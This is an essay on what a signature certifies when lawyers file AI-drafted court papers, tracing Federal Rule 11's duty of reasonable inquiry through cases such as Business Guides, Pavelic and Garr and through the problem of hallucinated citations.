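# What a Human Signature on AI-Produced Work Should Certify

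## What does a lawyer's signature on a court filing certify?

For most of the history of paperwork, the person who signed a document had either written it or knew the people who had. Now a lawyer can file a legal argument drafted by generative AI, software that produces text in response to a written request, and an engineer can approve a report that no colleague wrote. The recipient usually sees only the finished text and the signer's name, and has to decide from those how far to rely on the work.

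AI systems also make errors that readers do not expect from a competent person. A language model composes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so a court case it cites may not exist, and someone has to check a library of real decisions to find out. A model can easily invent a citation by accident because citations follow a fixed pattern of the parties' names, a volume number, a page and a year. False output that an AI system presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination". The Florida Supreme Court, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), described it as content that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate".

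Hallucinated citations have become a regular problem in American courts. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief citing authorities that AI had invented. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them, Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, a lawyer in the district working with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he still took responsibility for its errors. In another case, a federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions over a New York lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

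### What a signature can convey

A signature can convey several things, and a signer may intend one without the others. It can identify the person who signed. It can be a claim of authorship, meaning that the signer claims to have written the text. It can express approval, meaning that the signer adopts the text and accepts its consequences, whoever wrote it. It can also be a certificate, a set of statements about the work that the reader may rely on, such as that the signer has checked the figures.

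*Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009), a study by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, covers identity, authorship and approval. Its list of what signers may intend includes associating themselves with "the content of a document written by someone else". Executives already sign letters that assistants drafted, and nobody feels deceived. So if something is wrong with signing a machine's draft, it cannot be only that the signer did not write it.

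A signature can also certify a fact. *The Signature in Law*, a legal history of signatures, describes its use to confirm that one record is a true copy of another. A clerk who certifies a copy did not write the original, may disagree with it, and takes on none of its obligations. The clerk vouches only that the copy is accurate, and the reader relies on that. AI-produced work raises its hardest questions about this kind of vouching. When a lawyer signs a model's draft, the lawyer's identity and approval are usually clear, but the reader cannot see whether anyone reviewed the work, or how carefully.

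A signature also has what lawyers call a cautionary function, which is to warn people to take care before they commit themselves. Electronic signing may weaken that effect. *The Signature in Law* cites the psychologist E. Y. Chou's finding that an electronic signature suggests less personal involvement than a handwritten one. Richmond (2025) complains in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers too often treat signing court filings as a rote task, whether they do it by hand or electronically.

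### Why courts are a good place to look

American federal courts set out what a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies in *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Most occupations have no such written statement, and people learn what a signature certifies only after something goes wrong. Judges who penalise a signer under the rule must describe the conduct and explain the basis for the penalty. Each filing is also normally read by the opposing lawyer, who gains from finding its faults. There is therefore a large public record of cases in which judges found that signers had violated the rule, along with the judges' reasons.

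However, the committee that drafted the current version of the rule said in its 1993 notes that judges should not ordinarily have to explain a refusal to impose sanctions. Published decisions are therefore a better guide to what checking falls short than to what checking is good enough.

Rule 11 covers every "pleading, written motion, and other paper". A *pleading* is one of the few documents that set out what a civil case is about, chiefly the plaintiff's complaint and the defendant's answer. A *motion* asks the judge to order something, such as dismissing the case. "Other paper" includes *briefs*, the written arguments that support or oppose motions, where most citations to earlier decisions appear. The rule does not cover discovery, the stage at which the parties demand documents and answers from each other, because a separate rule governs the certificates there. It also does not apply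 to appeals, where courts have other powers to punish misconduct.

### The four statements

Part (a) of the rule requires at least one lawyer to sign each paper in the lawyer's own name. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly signs it.

Part (b) contains the certificate, which consists of four statements. The signer makes each one to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", formed "after an inquiry reasonable ...". Whether an inquiry is reasonable depends on such things as the time available.

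First, the signer certifies that the paper is not being filed for an improper purpose, such as harassing the opponent, causing needless delay or running up the cost of the case. AI changes little here, since the purpose that matters is that of the person filing.

The second statement is that existing law supports the paper's legal contentions, or that the signer has a "nonfrivolous argument for extending, modifying, or reversing existing law". Lawyers may therefore argue that a precedent is wrong, and under the 1993 notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, judges should be more tolerant of an argument that openly asks for a change in the law. The notes describe the test as objective, which means that judges compare signers with a reasonable person, and as intended to eliminate the "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous arguments. Hallucinated cases usually fall under this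 statement, because a decision no court ever made can't support an argument as existing law. But the statement is about the legal contention and doesn't separately mention citations, so it may not cover an imaginary case cited for a proposition that real cases support.

The third certification is that each factual contention has evidentiary support or is specifically flagged as likely to have it after further investigation. Flagging is allowed because plaintiffs often have good reason to believe something that only the defendant's files can confirm. They must still investigate what they can before filing, and they must stop pressing the point if the evidence never turns up. It is enough to have evidence that would get the contention past summary judgment (a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute), so a party can lose on the facts even though the certificate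 was true.

The fourth certification covers denials, which come mostly from defendants. The evidence must support a denial, or the signer must identify it as reasonably based on belief or a lack of information. Defendants may not deny what they know to be true, but they need not admit an allegation they believe is false just because they lack evidence against it.

Because of the opening qualification, all four statements are a certificate of inquiry, a promise that the signer checked, rather than a guarantee of result, a promise that the work is correct. A lawyer who inquired reasonably but was mistaken has kept the promise. Richmond quotes a federal appeals court that called the signature on a complaint "tantamount to a warranty", but on that court's account the lawyer warrants that the complaint complies with part (b), which requires reasonable inquiry.

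### Certifying without signing

A person can certify a paper without signing it, although the rule's heading still begins with the word "signing". The certification applies to anyone who presents a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it". In an example from the 1993 notes, a lawyer who insists on a claim during a pretrial conference presents it again, and the court assesses the duty by what the lawyer knows or should know at that point. Likewise, when a case moves from state to federal court, a party who urges the allegations in the state papers certifies them to the federal judge. The rule does not cover remarks made for the first time in oral argument, because people speaking without preparation say things they would not have written.

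A lawyer who neither drafted nor signed an AI-produced brief therefore still certifies it by arguing from it in court. A lawyer who signed in good conscience certifies it again by continuing to rely on a cited case after learning that the case does not exist.

### How a check on form became a duty to inquire

Lawyers had to sign court filings before their signatures certified anything about the grounds of a suit. Risinger (1976), in *Honesty in Pleading and Its Enforcement*, traced the signing requirement to the English Court of Chancery, which administered the body of law called equity, in the time of Sir Thomas More, chancellor from 1529 to 1532. Chancery officials called Masters had been examining each bill (the document that opened a suit) for rambling, irrelevant or scandalous matter. More gave that work to counsel, which brought them business because nobody could file without consulting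 them. By signing, counsel vouched only for the form of the bill, and apparently they did not even have to be shown the grounds of the suit.

The idea that a lawyer's signature guarantees good ground for a suit came from an 1838 treatise by Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court. He wrote that the object of the signature included the "responsibility and guaranty of counsel" on this point. In Risinger's view, Story was writing as much about what the signature should mean as about what it already meant. The Supreme Court put the idea into its equity rules in 1842, and a 1912 revision added that the signer had read the paper and was not filing it for delay. Neither the 1842 rules nor the 1912 revision set a penalty. Risinger could find no reported case or proceeding against a lawyer between 1842 and 1938 that depended on the phrase "good ground".

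Many state courts had meanwhile tried using oaths. New York's procedural code of 1848, largely the work of David Dudley Field, required the parties to swear to their pleadings. By Risinger's account, this sometimes made pleadings less honest, because lawyer and client could each leave responsibility to the other, the client by pointing to the lawyer's jargon and the lawyer by pointing to the client's oath. Rule 11 of the first Federal Rules, which took effect in 1938, dropped the general requirement of an oath and relied mainly on the lawyer's certificate. The lawyer certified that he or she had read the pleading, that to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, information and belief there was good ground to support it, and that its purpose was not delay.

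The 1938 rule let a judge strike the pleading or, for a wilful violation, discipline the lawyer, but it imposed no clear duty to investigate. *The History and Purposes of Rule 11* (Carter, 1985) explains that the rule, read literally, required the lawyer only to read the paper and believe in it. Carter, a federal trial judge in New York, described how his colleagues had wavered. In 1961 one of them found a violation by a lawyer who had sued for fraud on behalf of people he had never met, relying on memoranda whose authors he did not know. The lawyer had not known that the allegations were false, but he had made no inquiries. Courts eventually settled on a test of subjective good faith, which they found easily. One accepted the good faith of a lawyer whose only source was a *Wall Street Journal* article. Risinger counted eleven cases from 1938 to 1976 in which a court had found a violation.

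Sincerity was no longer enough after the rulemakers changed the standard in 1983. Signers now certified a belief "formed after reasonable inquiry" into both facts and law. A violation no longer had to be wilful, and judges who found one had to impose some sanction. Carter gives the example of a lawyer who believes in a filing but has not investigated it reasonably. That lawyer would have satisfied the old rule but would face sanctions under the new one. Anyone who files an AI-drafted brief honestly believing, without reasonable inquiry, that its cases are real is in the same position.

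The 1993 revision kept the duty of inquiry but made sanctions optional. It also gave a party who receives an opponent's motion for sanctions 21 days to withdraw or correct the challenged filing, and extended the certificate to cover later advocacy of a filing. The 2007 revision changed only the rule's style.

### The missing statement about reading

From 1938, the certificate began with the statement that the signer had read the paper. The drafters removed this statement in 1993 as "unnecessary", reasoning in their notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that the other obligations "obviously require" reading before filing. Logically they were right, since nobody can reasonably inquire into contentions they have not seen. But they were writing when every brief had at least one human reader, the person who wrote it, and a lawyer can now file an AI-written brief that no one has read.

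Florida never dropped the statement, and its state rule still closely follows the 1938 federal wording. By signing, a lawyer certifies that they have read the document, believe there are good grounds for it, and are not filing it for delay. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the rule so that the signature also certifies that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited". The justices also barred lower courts in the state from requiring their own certifications of accuracy or disclosures of AI use, which had come to vary from court to court.

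A day later, Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, proposed nearly the same words for Rule 11 in *Rules Suggestion*, hoping to prevent further standing orders from individual judges who see a gap in the rule. But a signature would certify different things under the two texts. In the Florida rule, the phrase about the signer's best knowledge and belief qualifies only the statement about good grounds, not the new representation. On its face, then, the new representation is false if a cited case does not exist, however carefully the signer searched. Barksdale's version would fall under the opening words of Rule 11(b), so the signer would certify a belief, formed after reasonable inquiry, that the authorities exist.

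Federal rulemakers have not yet taken up the idea. The only civil rules they proposed amending in August 2026 were Rules 5, 5.2, 6 and 55, according to the U.S. Courts' *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026). For now, a lawyer who signs a federal filing certifies nothing specific about its citations, and a judge who finds an invented case has to ask whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable.

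## How much checking counts as a reasonable inquiry?

Rule 11 requires a signer to make an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". It doesn't specify how many hours to spend on a paper or which sources to consult, and judges have been deciding what counts as reasonable, case by case, since 1983.

### Why a sincere belief is not enough

Under the objective standard, a signer can violate the rule even if they sincerely believe in the paper. In *Worldwide Primates, Inc. v. McGreal* (1996), Barkett, a federal appeals judge, described two steps. A judge first asks whether the claim was frivolous, given the facts and the law. If it was, the judge then asks whether the signer would have realised this after a reasonable inquiry.

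The signer in that case was Paul Bass, a lawyer for a company that traded in primates. An animal rights activist had sent one of the company's customers two letters criticising the company. The company's president, whom Bass had known for about 15 years, told him that the company had done two deals at no profit because of the letters. Bass sued the activist without asking how the losses had come about or how large they were. He also didn't ask to see the government documents she had enclosed, which supported what she wrote. If he had called the customer, he would have learned that its head had already told the company's president that the letters would make no difference. Barkett's court upheld a $25,000 sanction against Bass.

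Bass may well have believed his client, but the client's word was his only evidence. The California trial judge Schwarzer wrote in *Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11* (1985) that a signer needs facts solid enough to support a reasonable belief, and that "[s]uspicion, rumor or surmise will not do". Until someone looks at a case, a chatbot's statement that the case supports an argument gives the signer no more basis for belief than Bass had.

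A test of sincerity would also reward signers for not checking a paper, because if they check and find a problem, they can no longer claim to have believed in the paper.

### Which circumstances count

The committee that rewrote the rule in 1983 listed some of the relevant circumstances in its note: how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the paper took a plausible view of the law, and whether the signer depended on another lawyer, such as one who had passed the case on. Most of these are reasons a signer might have had to check less than usual. Bass could not claim, and did not argue, that he was short of time, that only his client could have told him the facts, or that he had depended on another lawyer.

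The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, added to the list in an employment discrimination case, *Thomas v. Capital Security Services, Inc.* (Johnson, 1988). All its judges sat together to resolve inconsistencies in the court's earlier decisions. The opinion gives separate factors for facts and for law. On the facts, a trial judge may also consider whether it was feasible to investigate before filing, how complex the issues were, and to what extent the facts could emerge only in discovery. On the law, the judge may consider how much time was available to prepare the filing, how plausible the legal view was, how complex the issues were, and whether the litigant had a lawyer.

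Johnson lists reliance on a client or another lawyer only among the factors for factual inquiry. That makes sense, because a client may be the only person who knows what happened at a meeting, whereas any lawyer can look up the law. Citing a hallucinated case is a failure of legal research, so the signer will find it hard to blame anyone else.

Courts can also use these factors to clear a signer. In a later case under the 1993 wording, the Fifth Circuit applied much the same factors and held that a trial judge had clearly erred in finding that a complaint was filed without a reasonable inquiry.

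### Judging without hindsight

The 1983 committee told judges to avoid "the wisdom of hindsight" and to ask what was reasonable to believe when the signer submitted the paper. Johnson compared this to a snapshot taken at the moment of signing. He concluded that Rule 11 did not require lawyers to re-examine a paper they had already filed, though each new paper needed its own inquiry. Powell and Saucer (1995), in *Revised Rule 11*, found that the 1993 revision had superseded only part of Johnson's opinion. Because the certificate now covers later advocacy, a judge can ask what was reasonable to believe each time a lawyer relies on the paper.

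Hindsight is hard to avoid because a sanctions hearing usually begins with a known error. Once a judge knows that a cited case doesn't exist, the need to look it up seems obvious. It is fairer to ask whether the signer could have known beforehand that this check was needed. The answer can change as people learn more about a tool. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot's citations before *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations notorious, had less warning than a lawyer who trusts them now.

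### Ten seeds and an hour of telephone calls

*Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1991, involved most of these ideas. Business Guides published directories for 18 areas of retail trade. It planted small errors in them that it called "seeds", such as transposed digits in an address or an entry for a business that did not exist. The company treated a seed in a competitor's directory as evidence of copying.

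On October 31, 1986, Business Guides sued Chromatic, a one-man company run from a garage in California. Business Guides asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant before hearing the case in full. Its president and a lawyer from its law firm, Finley, Kumble, signed the application. Business Guides alleged in accompanying sworn statements that ten of its seeds had appeared in Chromatic's directory, but did not say what was wrong with each listing.

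Three days before the hearing, the judge's law clerk telephoned the firm to ask for details of the ten seeds. The firm asked Michael Lambe, its client's research director, and then withdrew three of them. This was apparently the first time it had asked its client for details. The judge was suspicious, and the clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses in the listings and found no error in nine of the ten. The firm, unaware of the calls, drafted a new sworn statement for Lambe about the seven remaining seeds. On the morning of the hearing, Lambe crossed out a fourth seed, which he had found to be a correct listing, and signed the statement.

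The judge refused the order and asked a magistrate, a more junior judicial officer, to consider sanctions. The company and the firm attributed the nine mistakes to coincidence at two hearings and explained them only at a third. Business Guides normally planted its seeds before publication, but this time an employee had drawn up the list afterwards by looking for accidental misprints. She compared the printed directory with questionnaires that the businesses had filled in, and assumed the directory was wrong wherever the two differed. Sometimes the questionnaire was wrong, and proofreaders had corrected the error in the directory. Chromatic's listings matched those of Business Guides because both were accurate.

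The tenth seed was a fictitious company. Chromatic said that a Business Guides employee had sent in a questionnaire for this company so that Chromatic would publish the entry. Business Guides did not deny this, and the judge concluded that there had never been any evidence of copying.

The magistrate and the judge found that the company had violated the rule with its first filing, but they excused the law firm for that filing because the firm had reason to think the matter was urgent and had relied on an experienced corporate client. That excuse no longer applied once Lambe discovered, after only a few minutes' work, that three of the ten seeds were wrong. Those errors cast doubt on the other seven, and the speed of the discovery showed that checking them would take little time. The firm and the company both violated the rule by going ahead without checking them.

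The judge dismissed the lawsuit permanently and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66 to cover Chromatic's legal expenses and other costs. Chromatic had withdrawn its request for sanctions against the law firm, which had dissolved and was protected by bankruptcy law. The judge wrote that the company could have avoided the whole episode by spending an hour checking the seeds, as the clerk did. The company could have thought of that check without hindsight, because the case depended on ten listings and it could have asked real businesses whether nine of them were right.

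### Does the standard suit people who are not lawyers?

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the objective standard also applied to a client who had a lawyer but signed a paper as well. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that the client is often better placed than the lawyer to investigate the facts. If clients had no duty to inquire, a careless client could mislead a hurried lawyer and neither would be answerable. She accepted that what is reasonable for a client may differ from what is reasonable for a lawyer, particularly on questions of law.

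Justice Kennedy, writing for the dissenters, agreed that lawyers should meet an objective standard, but he would not have sanctioned a client who had a lawyer and acted in good faith. The rule had long placed duties on counsel, and he read it as covering only the people whose signatures it required. He also doubted that the majority's reading would make anyone more careful, because most clients who sign unnecessarily don't know they are taking a risk. Those who do know might be afraid to bring honest claims, especially urgent ones, since a short deadline makes a judge more likely to find later that the inquiry was inadequate.

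Kennedy also argued that judges know what care to expect from a lawyer but have no similar knowledge of how private companies conduct their investigations. The same difficulty arises when people outside the law sign AI-produced work. An objective standard requires a settled idea of what a competent person would check, and many occupations may not have one yet for AI output.

The 1993 revision moved the wording towards Kennedy's position. The certificate now binds "an attorney or unrepresented party", although a judge may still sanction a client who is responsible for a violation.

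### Three checks of an AI-written brief

Courts have no formula for reasonable inquiry, but the cases fit a working rule that the duty to check is greater when the stakes are higher, more time is available, the check is easier or there are warning signs.

Courts imposed several of the early sanctions because the missing check would have been easy. Schwarzer described a lawyer who filed an injury claim without finding out the date of the accident, and so missed that it was too late to sue. In another of his examples, a company and its lawyer had to pay $20,000 after the company alleged trademark infringement based on a single ten-dollar pair of jeans.

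Neither the committee nor Johnson listed the stakes as a factor, so that part of the rule is more an inference. But the judge in *Business Guides* stressed the possibly irreparable damage to Chromatic's business. O'Connor pointed out that Business Guides had filed its accusations under seal, so the judge had to assess them without hearing the other side.

A check is worth making if the harm an error would do, multiplied by the chance that the check will find one, outweighs the effort of checking. A warning sign raises that chance, which is why the same law firm could be excused for one filing and at fault a week later.

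Suppose that an AI model drafts a brief citing twenty cases, and a lawyer has to decide what to check before signing it.

The easiest thing to check is whether the cases exist. Looking up twenty citations in a legal database might take half an hour, and an assistant with no legal training could do it. This is the equivalent of the clerk's telephone calls. Invented citations are also a well-known fault of these models, so the lawyer has been warned. A tight deadline hardly ever excuses skipping this check, because a lawyer short of time can cite fewer cases. If one citation proves false, the lawyer should check all the others as well as deleting it. Lambe crossed out his fourth seed and signed for the rest, when he should have checked them all.

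Checking whether each case says what the brief claims takes longer. Someone with enough training to tell the court's ruling from its passing remarks has to read at least the relevant part of each decision. For twenty cases, that could easily take a day, so the time available matters here. A lawyer with a month to prepare has no good reason not to read them all, but one with a single afternoon might reasonably read the five that the argument depends on and cut the others from the brief.

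A lawyer can always do more to check whether an argument is sound. The work includes thinking of objections and searching for decisions that the model left out, and it may take years of experience to see where the reasoning is weak. Rule 11 requires the least here, since the signer certifies only that the argument is not frivolous. But the lawyer must at least understand the argument to judge whether it meets that standard.

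### Is "reasonable" too vague to guide anyone?

Critics of the 1983 rule complained that lawyers could not predict what judges would call reasonable. The best evidence for this comes from Kassin (1985), in *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions*. He sent each of 474 federal trial judges one of ten case summaries, adapted from real decisions, and 292 replied. Judges who read the same case often disagreed about whether there was a violation. The share who found one also ranged from 21% for one case to 97% for another, but that range is not a concern in itself, since some of the filings were worse than others.

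One summary concerned a deputy sheriff who sued because his employer had dismissed him without a hearing. Before his dismissal, he had admitted the facts behind charges of fraud and extortion. Of the 32 judges who read the summary, 12 found a wilful violation of Rule 11, 9 found a violation that was not wilful, and 11 found no violation. In five of the ten cases, more than a third of the judges disagreed with the majority about whether the lawyer had violated the rule.

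The judges were also poor at predicting one another's decisions. Those who would have made the losing side pay legal fees estimated on average that 63% of their colleagues would do the same, while those who would have refused estimated 14%. Many had not really adopted the objective standard. Among 175 judges who thought that the lawyer had acted in good faith but investigated inadequately, only 84 would have awarded fees, and few of the rest chose any other penalty, although the rule then required a penalty. Even Schwarzer, a strong supporter of the standard, allowed for differences between signers. In a passage that Kassin quotes, he suggested that failing to cite an unfavourable decision might be excusable in an inexperienced lawyer working alone but serious misconduct in a lawyer from a large firm.

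Court records also suggest that judges apply different standards. The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991), from the research agency of the federal courts, compared judges within five districts. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of his or her Rule 11 rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. These judges ruled on different motions, so the figures alone can't show that their standards differed. Kassin's study is stronger evidence because his judges read the same facts.

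Defenders of the rule can reply by pointing to how these rulings fared on review. Across the five districts, parties asked judges to reconsider 55 rulings on sanctions, and the judges reversed themselves three times. They also reversed only one of the 17 magistrates' decisions that parties challenged. The Federal Judicial Center took this as a sign of fairly high agreement. But review is a weaker test of agreement than Kassin's, because a reviewer starts from an existing decision. Appeals judges may also let a ruling stand that they would not have made themselves. Johnson's court had decided to overturn trial judges on sanctions only for an abuse of discretion. Judges overturned the trial court in about a quarter of published appeals, which probably over-represent reversals.

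Judges disagreed much less when the signer had checked almost nothing. In Kassin's version of the jeans case, the company's president had not read the complaint before his lawyers filed it, and his evidence for a nationwide conspiracy was one pair of jeans, made before his company had acquired the rights to the brand. Of 36 judges, 35 found a violation. Several of the closest splits were about whether a legal theory was good enough to argue, not how much the signer had checked. One theory was that a share prospectus had misled investors about tax, and another was that the notice announcing a campaign to recall a city councillor should have been in Spanish as well as English.

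The vagueness is therefore a much more serious problem for a lawyer deciding whether an AI-drafted argument is strong enough to file than for one deciding whether to look up the citations. Judges also seem more confident about lapses in legal research than in factual investigation, perhaps because they can repeat a search for a case themselves. When the judges in Kassin's study rated an inquiry as inadequate but not flagrantly so, 49% would have awarded fees if the weakness was in the law, compared with 36% if it was in the facts.

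A fixed list of checks would be clearer than "reasonable", but a signer could complete everything on it and still ignore an obvious warning, such as three bad seeds out of ten. A fixed rule works best where the check is quick and easy and the answer is yes or no. Florida's new requirement that cited authorities exist is one such rule, and a more flexible standard covers the harder question of whether the argument is good enough.

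## May a signer rely on work done by someone else?

Few lawyers produce a filing alone. An investigator may interview the witnesses while a junior colleague researches the law. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 accepted that a signer's reliance on another lawyer could affect how much checking was reasonable, but did not say how much reliance was allowed. The leading case on that question involved an alleged forgery.

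### The signer's own judgment

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) began when Northern Calloway sued Marvel and others for using his film script without permission. The complaint filed by his lawyer, Ray LeFlore, included documents that gave the defendants the right to develop the script. After the defendants pointed this out, LeFlore filed a new version alleging that they had forged Calloway's signatures on those documents. He later formed a partnership with Radovan Pavelic, signed papers in the firm's name and kept relying on the forgery claim. At trial, the judge found too little evidence of forgery to let the jury consider it, and the jury rejected all of Calloway's other claims.

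The judge ordered the firm to pay $100,000 because the forgery claim had no basis in fact and counsel had not investigated it enough. Pavelic objected that the firm had not existed for much of the lawsuit, and that Rule 11 allowed a penalty only against the person who signed. The judge accepted the first objection and ordered LeFlore to pay half of the sum instead. The Supreme Court accepted the second, by eight votes to one, so the firm did not have to pay the rest.

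Under ordinary partnership law, a firm answers for what its partners do on its behalf. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that Rule 11 was different because the signer could not leave the duty to "some trusted subordinate" or to a partner. He wanted lawyers to understand that a filing "is not a 'team effort' but in the last analysis yours alone". By signing, a lawyer represented that the paper was factually and legally sound and that "he personally has applied his own judgment". The rule then still required signers to certify that they had read the paper, and Scalia pointed out that nobody would take this to mean that someone else at the firm had read it.

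On this view, a signature can be false even when the work is good. If a colleague had written an excellent brief and LeFlore had signed it without thinking about it himself, he would still have misrepresented what he had done.

Scalia also concluded that if the duty was personal, the punishment should be too. Justice Marshall dissented on that point. He agreed that one person should take direct responsibility for each paper, partly so that the judge would know whom to ask about it, perhaps years later. But he thought a lawyer might take more care if a mistake could cost the whole firm money, and that a firm at risk of a penalty would have a reason to monitor its lawyers' work. Scalia conceded that firms might monitor more, but he thought it reasonable to believe that making the signer expect to bear the entire penalty would do more good.

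Neither justice had evidence about which approach made lawyers more careful. Marshall's approach seems better suited to firms where the signer has little say. In the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, Justice Kennedy imagined two senior partners who thought a pleading was marginal and had a junior associate sign it. The firm's lawyer, Jacob Laufer, replied that a judge could punish those partners for bad faith under the court's inherent powers. Punishment for bad faith would not cover partners who were merely careless. *Federal Rule 11*, a guide for practising lawyers that predates the decision, advised that when an associate files a paper on a partner's orders, the partner is the more appropriate person to penalise.

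### Firms became liable, but the duty stayed personal

The 1993 revision moved the rule on penalties towards Marshall's position. A judge may now sanction any lawyer, firm or party that violated the rule or is responsible for the violation. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a firm shares responsibility for a violation by one of its partners, associates or employees. The committee justified this by "established principles of agency", which Scalia had refused to apply. Today Pavelic's firm would normally have to share the penalty for papers that LeFlore signed after joining it.

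Sharing the penalty does not relieve the signer of the duty. Richmond, relying on the committee's 1993 note, writes that a lawyer who presents a paper still owes the court a nondelegable duty to comply with the rule. This is less obvious from the current wording than it was in 1989, because the rule no longer says that the signer has read the paper, and it requires a belief "formed after an inquiry" without specifying who must inquire. Support for the personal duty now comes mainly from the committee's note and from judges who still follow *Pavelic*.

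The duty applies even to a lawyer who signs as a favour for a colleague. In Richmond's view, the colleague who prepared the paper is responsible for any violation, and so is the lawyer who signed it, because signing presents the paper to the court. But penalties have been optional since 1993, and he sees a good argument against imposing one on a signer who was only helping and had no reason to suspect a problem.

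People without legal training can be in a worse position, because they may be unable to assess the argument they certify. In *Business Guides*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the personal, nondelegable duty to clients who sign, and a person without a lawyer has to sign. Some lawyers secretly write papers for such people, a practice that most federal courts condemn. In a 2018 New York case that Richmond cites, the judge said Rule 11's obligations fell on the plaintiff who used such a paper, not on the lawyer who wrote it. Other courts have warned they may sanction the lawyer as well.

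### Two lawyers who copied a complaint

Even a nondelegable duty cannot require the signer to do everything. The main case on how far a signer may rely on others is *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare, Inc.* (1994), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania.

On November 4, 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that insiders at U.S. Healthcare, including its chairman, had sold a lot of stock shortly before the price fell 17% in two days. James Malone, whose firm specialised in securities cases, read the article that morning. He looked through other press coverage, a report with five years of the company's financial figures, and official filings showing the insiders' trades. He had no client yet, so he telephoned Robert Greenfield, a shareholder in Florida, who agreed to sue if the firm believed there had been wrongdoing. Malone filed a complaint on behalf of Greenfield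 and other shareholders the same day, although Greenfield had not seen it.

Arnold Levin, a Philadelphia lawyer who thought highly of Malone's firm, had read the same article. Malone called him to discuss the merits of suing, told him about the research and, at Levin's request, faxed him the complaint. Levin read it, reread the article and decided that the case had merit. He then faxed the complaint to Harris Sklar, another Philadelphia lawyer, whose client Scott Garr owned U.S. Healthcare stock. Sklar also decided that the case had merit. On November 6 the two lawyers filed Malone's complaint for Garr and his wife, changing only the plaintiffs' names and the number of shares.

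U.S. Healthcare's lawyers had expected copies and had someone waiting at the clerk's office to collect them. They asked for sanctions that day, in a motion of more than 100 pages, including attachments.

The trial judge found that Malone had made a reasonable inquiry into the merits but had wrongly asserted that Greenfield could fairly represent the other shareholders. When Greenfield finally read the complaint, he told Malone to withdraw it, because he knew of no basis for it and his son did substantial business with U.S. Healthcare. The judge ordered Malone to pay $24,697.50 and Levin and Sklar to pay $1,428 each, and referred all three to the state's disciplinary board.

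Levin and Sklar appealed to the Third Circuit and lost. Judge Greenberg, writing for the court, accepted that signers may rely on other people for information. A lawyer in an accident case, for example, has to depend on witnesses because nobody can restage the accident for the lawyer. But Levin and Sklar had relied on Malone's inquiry "to justify the entire cause of action". They had taken from him both the facts and the conclusion that there was a case to bring.

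The two lawyers could easily have done more. Malone's office was a short drive away, and his documents were all public. No legal deadline was close, because the events had only just happened. Lawyers in class actions often file quickly in the hope of controlling the litigation, but Greenberg did not accept this as a reason to inquire less. He was most critical of their failure to read U.S. Healthcare's quarterly reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The complaint called the reports false, but the newspaper article had never suggested this, and neither lawyer claimed to have looked at them.

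Greenberg thought a second inquiry had a point even though Malone had already made a good one, because another lawyer could examine the same materials and disagree. Suppose that each of two lawyers would miss one unfounded claim in ten. If they judge independently, both will miss only about one in a hundred. If the second simply trusts the first, they will still miss one in ten, and the extra signature will falsely reassure the court. In practice the gain from independent judgment would be smaller, because lawyers who read the same file are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

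The opinion leaves some doubt about how much Levin and Sklar needed to do. Greenberg wrote that a signer must make a reasonable inquiry "personally", but he faulted them largely for ignoring what Malone had collected. The more natural reading is that they could have used Malone's file if they had studied it and reached their own conclusions. Greenberg did not need to find that the complaint was groundless, since in the majority's view a complaint filed without reasonable inquiry can violate the rule even if it turns out to have merit.

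A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled on another copied complaint in *In re Marathon Home Loans Federal Securities Litigation* (1993). The ruling was unpublished and does not bind later courts. The case involved two nearly identical complaints against the accounting firm Arthur Young. The lawyers who brought the first said they had spent more than 200 hours investigating, and the trial judge excused them for getting some facts wrong. Michael Guta, who signed the second, had read the first complaint and an auditing textbook, and had asked a state accountant about Arthur Young's general obligations. There was no evidence that he had consulted the first lawyers.

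The appeals court upheld the sanctions against Guta's firm. It said a signer may use other lawyers' work but must learn enough of the facts to certify the paper, and may not "gamble on the certification of some other lawyer". The two complaints contained essentially the same allegations, so the outcomes differed because of what each set of lawyers had done before signing.

### Local counsel

Local counsel present a harder problem, because courts often require them to sign work by lead lawyers from elsewhere. Some local counsel do little except file papers. During the *Pavelic* argument, one justice called the local counsel situation the "tougher case". The justice suggested that if a national firm had spent many hours on a document, it would generally be a waste of time for the local lawyer to do all the research. Laufer replied that the rule made one human being responsible so that responsibility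 would not be divided among too many people.

Rule 11 contains no exception for local counsel, and Richmond describes several who did not realize this in time. In *Val-Land Farms v. Third National Bank* (1991), potato growers sued a bank that had lent money to one of their customers, which was failing. One of their claims, under a law on the produce trade, was hopeless. Their two local lawyers argued that they should not be liable if they had relied on lead counsel in Chicago. The appeals court rejected this argument, saying that if they had, it was "so much the worse for them".

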